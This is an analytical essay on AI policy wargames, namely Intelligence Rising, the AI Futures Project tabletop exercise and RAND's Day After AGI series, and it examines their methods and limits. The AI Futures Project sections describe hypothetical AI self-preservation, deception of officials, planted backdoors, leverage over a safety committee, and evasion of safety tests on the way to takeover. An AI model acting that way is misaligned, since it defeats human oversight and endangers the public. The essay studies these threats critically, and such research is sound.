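For most of the patterns, Gruetzemacher and colleagues name the rule or part of the game involved, so readers can separate patterns the designers built in from those players could have avoided. The table gives the main source of each finding, though several have more than one.

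| Finding | Main source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outpace governments unless governments act early | The rules | Harms appear only after a product exists, and governments have two actions a turn |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | The rules | The United States faces an election every two turns and China faces none |
| Teams hoard talent and power | The rules | Talent speeds up research, and a big enough lead in any one score wins |
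| Nationalising companies is easier in China | The facilitator's rulings | American governments may have to pass extra rolls for Congress and the courts |
| Losing Taiwan's chips slows AI but doesn't stop it | The facilitator's rulings | The facilitator decides how much research capacity each team loses |
| China is predictable and careful about safety | How mostly Western players portray China | Players choose its policies from their own idea of the country |
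| China and Tencent act as one | How mostly Western players portray China | Nobody tells the two teams to merge |
| Companies call for safety and neglect it in private | The players' choices | The rules allow secrecy but don't require deceit |
| The runner-up attacks the leader | The players' choices | Teams can accept defeat or negotiate, though the facilitator influences which attacks look possible |
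| Teams break treaties | The players' choices | They can comply, though the facilitator asks whether they want to cheat |
| No team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | The players' choices | The facilitator offers the delay in almost every game |

Findings that follow from the game's rules can be true, but seeing them recur in 43 games adds no evidence for them. The players' choices are more informative because players could have chosen differently. Still, those choices show only what people do when they have something to win and a few minutes to decide.

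This difference matters for the paper's advice on nationalisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that nationalisation, especially alongside international agreements, gave players the best chance of winning. They recommend that governments study it early, and suggest that the United States prepare the legal means to do it at short notice. In the game, nationalising a company puts two of the four teams under one command, so coordination necessarily becomes easier. A real takeover might also drive away the company's best researchers or delay its safety work for a year, but these setbacks would occur in the game only if the facilitator thought of them. The games are therefore a reason to study nationalisation, but they can't show that it would work.

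The rules guarantee American elections, but the players decide what a new president does. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually upset existing agreements and tended to end badly. The facilitators noticed that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. They still interpret the wide variety of Republican presidents in the games as further evidence that political stability in the United States is critical, but it could equally mean that the players were guessing.

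In March 2025, two months after a Republican president took office, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the race was "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was now happening in reality. He added that safety could sometimes remain a priority if governments treated it as part of national security. Players bring their opinions about the two parties into the game, so the match between the games and later events may only mean that those opinions were correct.

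### Why no team waited

According to the paper, no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI over imminent safety concerns, not even teams whose members knew about the dangers and had spent the game talking about them. Facilitators explicitly offered the choice to delay in almost all games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that games often went better when players paused AI development before anyone had reached AGI or Comprehensive AI Services. This is compatible with the previous finding because the teams faced different decisions. A team that joins an earlier pause doesn't yet have a finished system, and it can make its agreement depend on the others stopping too. A team that is ready to deploy is one roll away from victory, and if it waits, a rival may steal its work, attack it or deploy first. The four-hour session may also be ending, with no turns left in which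 waiting could help.

This helps explain why some groups could pause together early while no team would wait alone at the end. Part of the benefit of the early pauses comes from the rules, because pausing gave teams time to finish safety research, which improves the odds of the final roll. Some of it may also come from the groups, because players who can agree on a pause are probably better at cooperating in general. The facilitators describe such caution as "perhaps less realistic", so they don't expect it to come easily to real governments either.

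The end of the online game supports this explanation. China had already defeated its rivals, so it lost very little by spending years checking its safety procedures before full deployment. The facilitators presumably didn't count this as a delay over an imminent concern, but it shows that the finding depends heavily on how such a delay is defined and on whether the leading team still has rivals.

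Seeing no delays in 43 games is also compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate of up to about 7%, or one delay in every 15 games. This assumes that each game gave one team the choice and that the games were independent. If a team would delay with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no delays is (1 − *p*)⁴³. That chance is 42% when *p* is 2%, 11% when *p* is 5%, and 5% when *p* is about 6.7%.

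Even this limit is too precise, because not every game reached the choice. A few ended early when a team gained a decisive lead in cyber power, and the facilitators offered a delay only in "almost all" games. If 30 games had reached the choice, the limit would be 9.5%. Because memory is unreliable, we might count only the 17 games with completed forms, which would raise the limit to 16%. Several teams may have faced the choice in the same turn of some games, but they were watching one another, so counting each team separately would not make the limit more reliable.

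The games weren't independent either. The same three people put the question to players from overlapping social circles, under the same victory conditions, and at least one player had played before. Anything the games had in common could have produced the same answer each time. For example, players who have waited four hours for the final dice roll may want to see it. If so, 43 more games with the same ending would produce 43 more refusals without revealing anything new. Facilitators could learn more by offering the delay with two turns still to play, or by telling the leading team that no rival can catch up.

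Finally, the calculation is based on the behavior of players, which may differ from that of real companies. An executive who deploys an unsafe system might be among its victims, a danger players don't face, and this could make real companies more careful. But executives also have investors to satisfy and fortunes at stake, which could make real companies less careful. Only four of the games were for AI companies, and some of the staff in those games must have been playing governments. There is no sound way to turn a rate of up to 7% among these players into a rate for Google or OpenAI.

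The finding is hard to dismiss because so many of the players cared about AI safety. If they wouldn't wait, people who care less might seem even less likely to. This argument is weaker because the players didn't believe anything was at stake. But people at a real company could also conclude, as the Alphabet player did, that a careful company should get there before a careless one.

### What the facilitators learned from repeated play

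The experience also made the facilitators much more worried that a race could lead to war. They think a state that is behind may see a rival's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking, unless a treaty already protects its independence. They came to believe that if one AI system becomes dominant, it is critical to guarantee that both democratic and non-democratic governments will survive. But they also became more aware of how hard it would be to write such a guarantee, because a country that had just acquired overwhelming power would need some way to prove in advance that it would keep its promise.

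All three facilitators live in Britain or the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. Over the years they nevertheless grew more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, especially if an agreement secured the autonomy of Western states. Part of their reasoning is a value judgement that doesn't depend on the games, namely that losing a race is better than a global catastrophe. They also observed that in the games China won, teams had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. This is weak evidence about the real China because the players were mostly European and American. The facilitators noticed that these players were less comfortable in Chinese roles, and that a confident portrayal wasn't necessarily accurate.

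The facilitators now also think that giving companies and governments better information won't be enough, and that safety advocates should focus on changing these actors' incentives. They think some laboratories or states should pay for safety research that everyone can use, even if others benefit without paying. They became less certain about the future, and say they swing between optimism and pessimism.

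It's hard to tell how much of this came from the game. Nobody recorded the facilitators' opinions in 2020, and they spent the next four years working on AI as it advanced rapidly. They admit that ChatGPT's release midway through that period caught them emotionally unprepared, though they say they were able to think it through and change their work accordingly. They suggest that exercises like theirs could help decision-makers stay level-headed in unfamiliar situations. That is plausible, but plenty of people who had never played the game also adjusted to ChatGPT.

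Repeated facilitation can also bias the facilitators. A facilitator who has seen several runner-up attacks may start to regard them as normal, and then be more likely in the next game to rule that such an attack can succeed, or to mention the option to a player who hasn't thought of it. The attack then becomes another example of the pattern. This can happen without any dishonesty, and adding more games with the same facilitators would strengthen the effect. A facilitator with different expectations might notice it quickly, as might an observer who recorded which ideas came from the players.

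Players often resisted the facilitators' suggestion that a single company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this resistance under misconceptions and cite the East India Company as a precedent for such a company, though they allow that the players may have been judging markets realistically. They present the players' willingness to race as an insight about AI, but their resistance to corporate domination as a possible blind spot. If players' behaviour is treated as evidence, it should also be treated as evidence when it contradicts the designers' views.

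Years of facilitation are probably most useful for learning about players. After dozens of games, a facilitator knows that teams forget about cybersecurity until someone steals from them, that people playing governments run out of ideas for regulation, and that most players don't see how an early policy will limit their later choices. Designers of training courses for officials could use this knowledge without first deciding whether the game predicts the future.

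### The missing study of the players

According to CSER, the game's first purpose is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams and students. The facilitators believe it works. They saw large changes in players' beliefs and think many participants left with more humility about strategy and a better understanding of other actors' motives. They call these impressions, formed by talking to people during the games and immediately afterwards.

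Better data should exist, because CSER says that the team surveyed participants before and after the exercise and observed them during play. It also said that a series of publications would appear "shortly". In 2025 Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised a more rigorous study using surveys and interviews. As of December 2026, no such study seems to have come out. It would be the most direct test of whether the game teaches its players, which is its main purpose.

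Such a study is feasible. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) collected 28 questionnaires on what players experienced and learned in Age of Intelligence, a game about AI with 30 participants. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

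If Intelligence Rising has a similar effect, it will change newcomers' opinions much more than those of the well-informed groups who made up most of its players. The Harvard survey also shows the limits of this method. It measured opinions on the day, among people who had chosen to attend, and couldn't show whether their new estimates were more accurate than their old ones. If a game is designed to make a risk feel plausible, its designers could count more worried players as a success even if those players had learned nothing true. To find out what players had learned, researchers could test their knowledge of AI governance some months later and compare them with people who had spent four hours reading about it instead of playing.

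## The AI Futures Project's exercise, in which someone plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, the teams build the most powerful AI, and dice determine at the end whether it is safe. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts the development of AI, runs an exercise in which dice set the AI's values at the start, and one participant then plays the AI for the rest of the session. A group can use this to explore how an untrustworthy AI might treat the people in charge of it. But the AI soon becomes much cleverer than the person playing it, so someone has to decide what the AI can achieve.

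The exercise developed alongside the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about an American company that builds superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI. According to the project's *About Us* page, there have been over 30 runs. The total is probably higher by now, since people were still playing new variants in 2026. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

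### The table and the clock

Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, published an account of one run in June 2025. A dozen people took part, and the roles they played included the US president, the president's chief of staff, and the entire AI safety community. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, mentions other roles: the leading AI company's management, its safety team, China, and the press and public. The facilitator, whom the listing calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain.

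The Montréal organisers ask players to do what their actor realistically would, given what it knows and wants. This gives players less reason to race for its own sake than in Intelligence Rising, where a three-point lead can win the game.

In the version that the AI Futures Project describes, 8 to 14 people play for four hours. The scenario starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because it is the last point in their story that they consider close to a robust prediction. They think governments are unlikely to intervene heavily before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards. They also think no AI company will soon be secure enough to keep China out. The Montréal session's scenario starts in January 2028, presumably because forecasts have changed.

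Because the game starts so late, players face the hardest decisions immediately, but they can't improve the company's security before the theft or negotiate limits while the AI is still weaker than its developers. A run therefore can't show whether these earlier measures would have worked.

Each half-hour round covers one to three months, and AI improves at the pace of the story. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives about nine months into the story. Six rounds of two months each would cover a year, so a group that does nothing to slow AI down will normally reach superintelligence before the session ends. The organisers report that most runs end with superintelligence, but this is largely a result of the schedule.

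AI 2027 says this stretch of progress could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At the slowest pace, the nine months would become almost four years and include an American presidential election. At the fastest, everything would happen within a single round. Players' choices at one pace may be a poor guide to what they would do at another.

The AI Futures Project reports that cyberattacks occur in every run, as one would expect in a scenario that begins with a theft by hackers. Sometimes Taiwan is invaded, and "in a few cases" the conflict becomes a world war. Sometimes the governments pay too little attention and lose power to the leading company. These events are more informative than the cyberattacks because the starting situation doesn't require them. But, as in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator influences how far a conflict escalates.

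### Dice for the AI's values

Before play begins, the person playing the AI rolls dice to determine its values. The organisers use dice because they think nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably behave as its developers want, and Adler agrees. The AI he rolled wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival above doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose.

The player has to decide from this one sentence how the AI would behave over several hours of play. An AI with these values may have no conflict with people until someone proposes to shut it down or replace it. It could then cooperate, hide its preference or try to put a copy of itself out of reach. The AI also gets better at training new AI systems over the rounds, so the player has to consider whether a more capable successor would protect it.

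The AI's values can also be mixed. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, described a 2026 game in which the AI sought power but observed some ethical limits. It also wanted to follow its specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. The group used OpenAI's real specification as a reference. Where the AI wanted to follow it, the player ranked principles such as human rights above obedience to the system prompt, which is an operator's standing instructions to the AI. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the prompt.

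Sometimes the roll decides the ending. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, Mowshowitz (2024) describes an early version of the game, played at a conference in November 2024. He played OpenAI's Sam Altman until another die roll made Altman lose a power struggle over a merged American AI project. He then played Elon Musk. The company tried to warn the president about its AI, but she was busy with geopolitics. The players eventually agreed on a pause that was too loose to work. The game still ended well because the AI had, by a roll of the dice, something close to true morality. He thinks it would have ended badly one way or another with a misaligned AI, which he considers far more likely in such a scenario.

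This limits what the organisers could learn by counting good endings. Suppose the dice produce an AI with good values in 30% of runs. If players reach a good ending in 80% of those runs and in 10% of the others, the overall share is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%, or 31%. If the organisers changed the dice so that 60% of AIs had good values, the share would rise to 52% even if the players did nothing differently. The overall figure therefore depends on how likely the organisers think good values are. The 80% and 10% would be more useful, because they would show how often players get a bad ending despite a lucky roll and how often they get a good one after an unlucky roll.

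Mowshowitz drew the related lesson that preventing wins from turning into losses has to be a priority, alongside rescuing situations that are going badly. A group with a well-behaved AI can still start a war or let one person seize power.

### A cautious America and a cautious China

Kwa played two variants of the exercise and compared them. The first resembled Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. In Kwa's variant, the US government was much more worried about AI and more competent than the organisers expect, and it led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible. In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance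 through AI unacceptable. The other human players acted roughly as the organisers expect their real counterparts to.

In the Plan A game, the humans won easily because they managed to pause. In Optimal China, the AIs won easily.

Kwa attributes the difference to what each side could expect without a deal. In the first game, the United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. Because China could expect to lose, it would accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to oppose the United States by supporting it. In the second game, China wanted the pause but had nothing to offer the Americans, who were ahead and weren't worried about a takeover. Even if China led in safety and put all its resources into catching up in computing power, it would still be in a weak position.

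To illustrate with invented numbers, let control of the whole future be worth 1, and suppose the United States is certain to win the race but believes that its AI will then seize control with probability *t*. Racing is worth 1 − *t* to the Americans, so they will accept a safe deal only if it gives them a larger share than that. A government that puts *t* at 60% will accept anything above 40%, which leaves plenty of room for an agreement. A government that puts it at 5% will demand more than 95%, which the Chinese government in the second game would presumably see as the American dominance it wanted to prevent.

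China could improve its position by persuading the Americans that AI is more dangerous than they think, or by making the race less attractive to them. If threats against American data centres halved the Americans' chance of winning, racing would be worth only about 0.48 to the government that puts *t* at 5%.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. He agreed that its situation was rough, but wanted to try again and see whether it could win by pushing harder for a deal early. Kwa pointed out that the game starts late, nine months before superintelligence, so China has little time to act.

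One run of each variant is far too few to tell whether China lost because of its position or its players. The runs may also have differed in the AI's values, and the AI in the second game happened to be very power-seeking. If the roll had produced a less power-seeking AI, the same weak China might have ended up in a safe world. The design also settled much of the question in advance, because the first American government was set up to want a pause strongly and the second to be as indifferent as the organisers expect the real one to be. Kwa's reasoning about leverage is more useful than the two results, because people can test it against what they know about real computing power and alliances.

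Another of his observations also holds regardless of who was playing. Non-nuclear missile strikes destroyed much of the world's stock of AI chips, which made Taiwan, the largest source of new ones, even more important. As an invented example, if the stock equals 24 months of Taiwan's production, one more month adds about 4%. If strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, a month's production adds about 17% to what is left. Kwa noted that the same thing could happen without a war if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

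### How many AIs should there be?

Kwa's account led to a discussion of how many separate AIs the game should model. One reader expected future AIs to get many of their goals from system prompts and the software around them, with the company's specification acting mainly as a constraint. Thousands or millions of AIs could then be equally intelligent because they run on the same model, but have different goals. The reader worried that a game with one to four AIs would leave out most of this variety.

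Participants replied that the game did include many factions, but that they were very unequal. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres all had essentially the same system prompt and worked towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of the world's AIs at first and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled around 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. The rest could do little more than cause trouble or shout warnings. During part of the game, the general public also had access to the most advanced AIs. This didn't change the outcome much, though it might have if there had been a pause.

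This is a reasonable simplification if AIs with the same prompt act together. But when one person plays all of them, they cooperate automatically. A million copies share every plan instantly, and none misunderstands the others or reports them to the safety team. Real copies would have to communicate, perhaps through channels that people can read or block. The AI player in Kwa's game partly corrected for this by having AIs with different system prompts come into conflict. Even so, a single player probably makes AIs look more united and less intelligent than they would be.

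### Playing something cleverer than yourself

Adler admits that he is not a superintelligence, and this limitation matters most when the AI tries to persuade someone. The person playing the AI can announce that it will talk the president into something, but can't produce the argument that would convince a real president, so the facilitator has to decide what that argument would achieve.

Suppose an AI wants control of security at every American data centre. It tells the president's chief of staff that Chinese hackers are already inside and that only an AI can respond quickly enough. The person playing the chief of staff doesn't believe this claim. The facilitator could respond in at least three ways.

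| Ruling | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The chief of staff's player decides | The chief of staff refuses and orders an audit, which exposes the AI. Frightened governments agree to a pause |
| A superhuman persuader would succeed | The chief of staff signs the order. By the next round, nobody can switch the AI off |
| A die decides, with success on a 4 or more | Either of the above, with equal probability |

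The people, their decisions and the AI's plan are the same in every row, but the world is safe in one ending and lost in another. Someone who saw only one run might reach a different conclusion about whether governments can handle a deceptive AI, depending on which run it was.

Small differences in a facilitator's assumptions can also change the outcome a lot. Suppose an AI needs help from one of ten important people and tries each of them once. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the AI finds a helper 18% of the time. At 5% the figure is 40%, and at 20% it is 89%. Nobody knows which of these rates is realistic for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Mowshowitz found that when superhuman persuasion appeared had a big effect on his game, as did other assumptions about how the technology develops.

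Kwa came away thinking that an AI could effectively take over by persuasion early in the game, when it was very good at it but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain point, everyone important needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can use any conflict between humans to advance their own goals. He described how this could corrupt even an AI that follows its specification and accepts correction. The AI advises the people who write the specification, they gradually rewrite it to reflect the AI's values, and the AI then follows the new version, so it never has to disobey anyone. Kwa wasn't sure real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

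As in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator's expectations can affect these rulings. In *AI 2040*, the organisers write that they don't expect humans to keep effective control of superintelligent AI if the race continues, so they will probably find a successful manipulation more plausible than a failed one.

Some routes to an AI takeover don't need a generous ruling. Mowshowitz was struck by how much pressure everyone in his game was under to trust the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful and aligned, because any team that refused to delegate to them expected to lose to one that did. A person can play a helpful assistant convincingly, so this finding depends much less on guesses about superhuman abilities. It does depend on the scenario's fast pace and fierce competition, which give a cautious team very little time to catch up.

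The results mean different things depending on how the AI won or lost. If it wins with tricks that a clever person could think of and that other players fell for without being told to, a real superintelligence could presumably do at least as well against similar opponents. If it wins because the facilitator declared an argument irresistible, the result depends on that declaration. If it loses, the person playing it may simply have been weak at the game. The Plan A game is a partial exception, because a successful pause stops the AI from becoming superhuman.

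Other designs could reduce the facilitator's power without removing it. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026), an essay by a game designer about a different exercise, proposes giving AI players specific abilities as more advanced models come into use, and keeping the AI's current abilities secret from the other players. These rules would make runs more consistent, but the designer would still have to guess in advance what each level of AI can do. A commenter on the essay suggested letting an online crowd play the AI, since many people can consider more options than one. The crowd might well find better plans, but someone would still have to judge whether those plans succeed.

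Another commenter, who had played the AI Futures Project's game, wished the simulation could respond accurately to players' creative strategies. The results seemed limited by the game master's need to decide quickly. A facilitator with a dozen people waiting may have only a minute to work out the effects of an unprecedented cyberattack.

### From the games to the story and back

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time until the story reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. *AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the story. The project's credits give a less specific count of "more than a dozen" exercises, with hundreds of participants.

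One author used the wargames to answer a reader's objection to the story. In the more hopeful of its two endings, a company committee cuts a misaligned AI off from its memory bank before it can react. The reader asked why the AI, which was in charge of cybersecurity, hadn't protected itself earlier. It could have planted a backdoor, let a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaked embarrassing information about committee members who favoured caution. The author called this the best objection so far. He replied that none of these things had happened in the wargames, but conceded that the players might have lacked imagination.

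That possibility is serious because a human reader thought of three strategies that the people playing the AI had apparently never used. The author also argued that some of these strategies would be risky for the AI, which defends the ending better than their absence from the games does. Twenty-five groups of people can suggest what a superintelligence might do, but their games can't rule out any strategy.

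The story has in turn shaped the exercise, which now begins with the story's version of April 2027 and follows its pace. A run that ends like the story is therefore not independent support for it, because both depend on the same assumptions about how fast AI improves and how easily China can steal it. A run that departs from the story could be more useful to the authors, particularly if the players had good reasons for doing something unexpected. Mowshowitz heard that the one group with something like a national security background had produced a rather hopeful game, and wanted to know whether that would happen again.

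The organisers call their project "an impossible task" and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go, except with even less help from past cases. They still think it is worth attempting, just as they think it is worthwhile for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. In their experience, describing a whole future in detail reveals questions and connections they had missed and changes how likely some possibilities seem. *AI 2040*, which also drew on tabletop exercises, applies this reasoning to policy. It argues that most proposals for governing AI stop seeming workable when someone tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which they succeed.

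The comparison with Taiwan is a better reason to play such games than to believe their results. Military planners can start with known numbers of ships and missiles, but there are no such figures for how persuasive an AI is. The organisers' point about missed questions is stronger, since a game can reveal a problem without being an accurate forecast. In Optimal China, the American companies' safety tests missed the AI's power-seeking because they checked mainly for blatant misbehaviour, which the AI avoided. That outcome depends partly on the facilitator's judgement of whether the tests would fail in reality, but researchers can check what real tests measure. Kwa did not know of any good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is hard to build realistic situations in which to test for them.

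## Crisis exercises for officials and executives: RAND's Day After AGI series

Nobody plays the AI in RAND's Day After AGI exercises. The organisers write down in advance what it has done, so the facilitator doesn't have to decide during play what a very capable AI can achieve, as the facilitator of the AI Futures Project's exercise does. The players, usually acting as senior members of the US government, discuss how to respond. They can't win or lose, and no dice decide whether their plan works. RAND wants to learn what officials would need to know and have ready in a crisis. Its reports then suggest where the government might invest, though what people ask for in a two-hour meeting may not be what the country needs.

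### The day after and the day before

The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, a critical history of such exercises, recounts that 100 million Americans watched the film and that Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views on nuclear war. In the early 1990s, RAND built a method around the phrase, in which participants first face a disaster, then ask what they should have done the day before. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) applied the method to nuclear proliferation and the future role of nuclear weapons in American defence in *"The Day After..." Study*.

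The closest forerunner of the AI series dates from 1995, when RAND ran exercises to support a board on information warfare that the US Secretary of Defense had just set up. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes the scenario, a conflict around 2000 in which Iran threatens Saudi Arabia and hackers attack computer networks in the United States. Senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry played it six times in five months, while the organisers kept revising it. The organisers hoped to identify schools of thought, and perhaps a rough consensus, on what to do next.

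Participants widely agreed that the government needed a single office in charge, close to the president, and that this office should first assess how vulnerable the country was. They also liked the idea of a "minimum essential information infrastructure", the smallest set of systems, procedures, laws and tax incentives that would keep the country running during a sophisticated attack. The organisers had introduced this idea into the exercise, so the participants' approval showed that it appealed to experienced people, but not that they would have asked for it unprompted. Molander and colleagues recommended studying whether it was feasible.

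### How a run works

A Day After AGI exercise lasts two hours, has ten to 16 players and requires no preparation. In the usual version, the players form the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their department but don't have to imitate its head, which *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) calls "light roleplay". Some groups skip the government roles and draw on their own experience instead.

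The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staff has prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, they receive a new briefing, usually about a worsening crisis. At the end, the facilitator asks players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also backcast, working backwards to find what could have prevented the crisis or limited the damage.

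RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that wants to disconnect every data centre on the first day presumably hears much the same second briefing as a group that wants to wait. Fixing the turns makes runs easier to compare than those of Intelligence Rising and prevents the facilitator from deciding what the players' actions achieve. But the players never find out whether their plan would have worked, and the organisers can still influence the discussion because they write the courses of action.

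The short format lets RAND run the games often. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, wrote in October 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per run. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of runs is now in the hundreds, with players from government, industry, universities and other countries.

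### What RAND takes from the discussion

Smith and colleagues think AGI's effects are too large and too uncertain for the US government to deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They think policy is more likely to emerge from crises, though officials can prepare by planning for them. They think games suit this problem because, as the policy researcher Edward Parson has argued, games help people explore how the parts of a problem relate before anyone understands it well.

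RAND's analysts therefore look for three things in the notes from each run. A key issue is a judgement that the players' recommendations depend on, such as who launched an attack. A capability is something the players wish they had, such as a quick way to trace the attacker. A playbook is a response plan that someone should write and check beforehand, such as the steps for approaching a rival government about a shared threat.

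The reports contain no predicted outcomes, and the exercises couldn't produce any because they end with the players' recommendations. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The same article also describes the project as testing whether society can keep control when machines develop faster than people can react. A Day After exercise can't test that, because the players' recommendations don't affect the fictional AI.

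Some of the capabilities in the reports are the analysts' inferences. Notetakers record what players ask for and also what their discussion implies would be useful. In the Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players said they would need to understand the AI system to respond well. Smith and colleagues concluded from this that the government needed to be able to study AI models quickly. The inference is reasonable, but a reader can't always tell whether players asked for a capability or an analyst inferred it.

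### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, affecting self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

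The organisers chose this crisis to cover both AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over an AI in one scenario, not because they considered it likely. They decided to "lean into" loss of control because people often describe its potential scale as very large.

In the first turn, players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act assertively to stop China from moving elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate within days to lock down their networks. Players couldn't combine these responses, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation.

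They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which they called no-regret options. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attacker is either China or a rogue AI. The right response to the attacker is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and the no-regret measures alone are worth 0.3 in either case. If a committee gives its main suspect a probability of *p*, acting on that suspicion has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, which is better than 0.3 only if *p* is above 65%. If the committee initially considers both suspects equally likely, an investigation that identifies the right attacker 60% of the time won't change what it should do, but one that is right 80% of the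 time raises the value of its best option from 0.3 to 0.6. A demand for fast attribution should therefore include some idea of how reliable the attribution must be, particularly when a mistake could start a war.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. All four thought they would need China's help and wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for such an emergency. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but didn't settle the question. Some players wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

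Nearly all the plans involved coordinating with companies, allies and civil society, but one group noticed that AI agents that had spread this far would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems needed to do it. This group asked for a secure means of communication. The report's summary says "many participants" considered secure communications and backup systems necessary, although the detailed account credits the concern about compromised networks to this one group. An engineer could check whether the government's emergency communications depend on public networks, and the answer would matter even if only one of the four groups raised the question.

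### Who sat on the committee

Smith and colleagues count the players by background. The totals in this table are sums of their figures.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
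| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts, and the fourth run was the only one in which every player had government experience. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts. The report's text describes two of the groups as mixing former principals with analysts and the other two as including principals in roles they knew first-hand, but the table shows no principals in the third run.

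RAND invited officials mainly for their agencies' work on AI or national security, for the interest they had shown in AI, or on the recommendation of other invitees or RAND's own experts. People chosen this way probably take AI risks more seriously than the average member of a real Principals Committee. Some analysts were colleagues of the people who wrote the scenario, so they may have shared its assumptions.

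This matters little for collecting ideas, and the analysts may well have thought of problems that busy officials would have missed. It matters much more for learning how a real committee would behave, because a former deputy secretary knows which requests the Treasury will resist and how long the Pentagon takes to answer, while a junior analyst mostly has to guess.

For this reason, a comparison of the third and fourth runs would have been interesting. But Smith and colleagues usually report how many groups raised a point but not which ones, so readers can't tell whether the officials and analysts wanted different things. With one run of each kind, a difference could also have come from chance or from the organisers' changes to the scenario, though it would still have given RAND something to look for in later runs.

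### Moonshots, a pandemic and an economic crisis

In the six runs of Two Moonshots, the uncertainty is about the technology itself. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a first turn in which US intelligence reports that China's leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for support.

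Players had to judge whether either claim was true. They also debated what was holding American companies back, and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Some considered giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players' advice depended on what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or obstruct China's, while those who worried most about the technology's dangers were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. The definition of AGI mattered too, because players who thought it would give a decisive advantage to the first country to build it thought there was less time and wanted to bypass normal government procedures.

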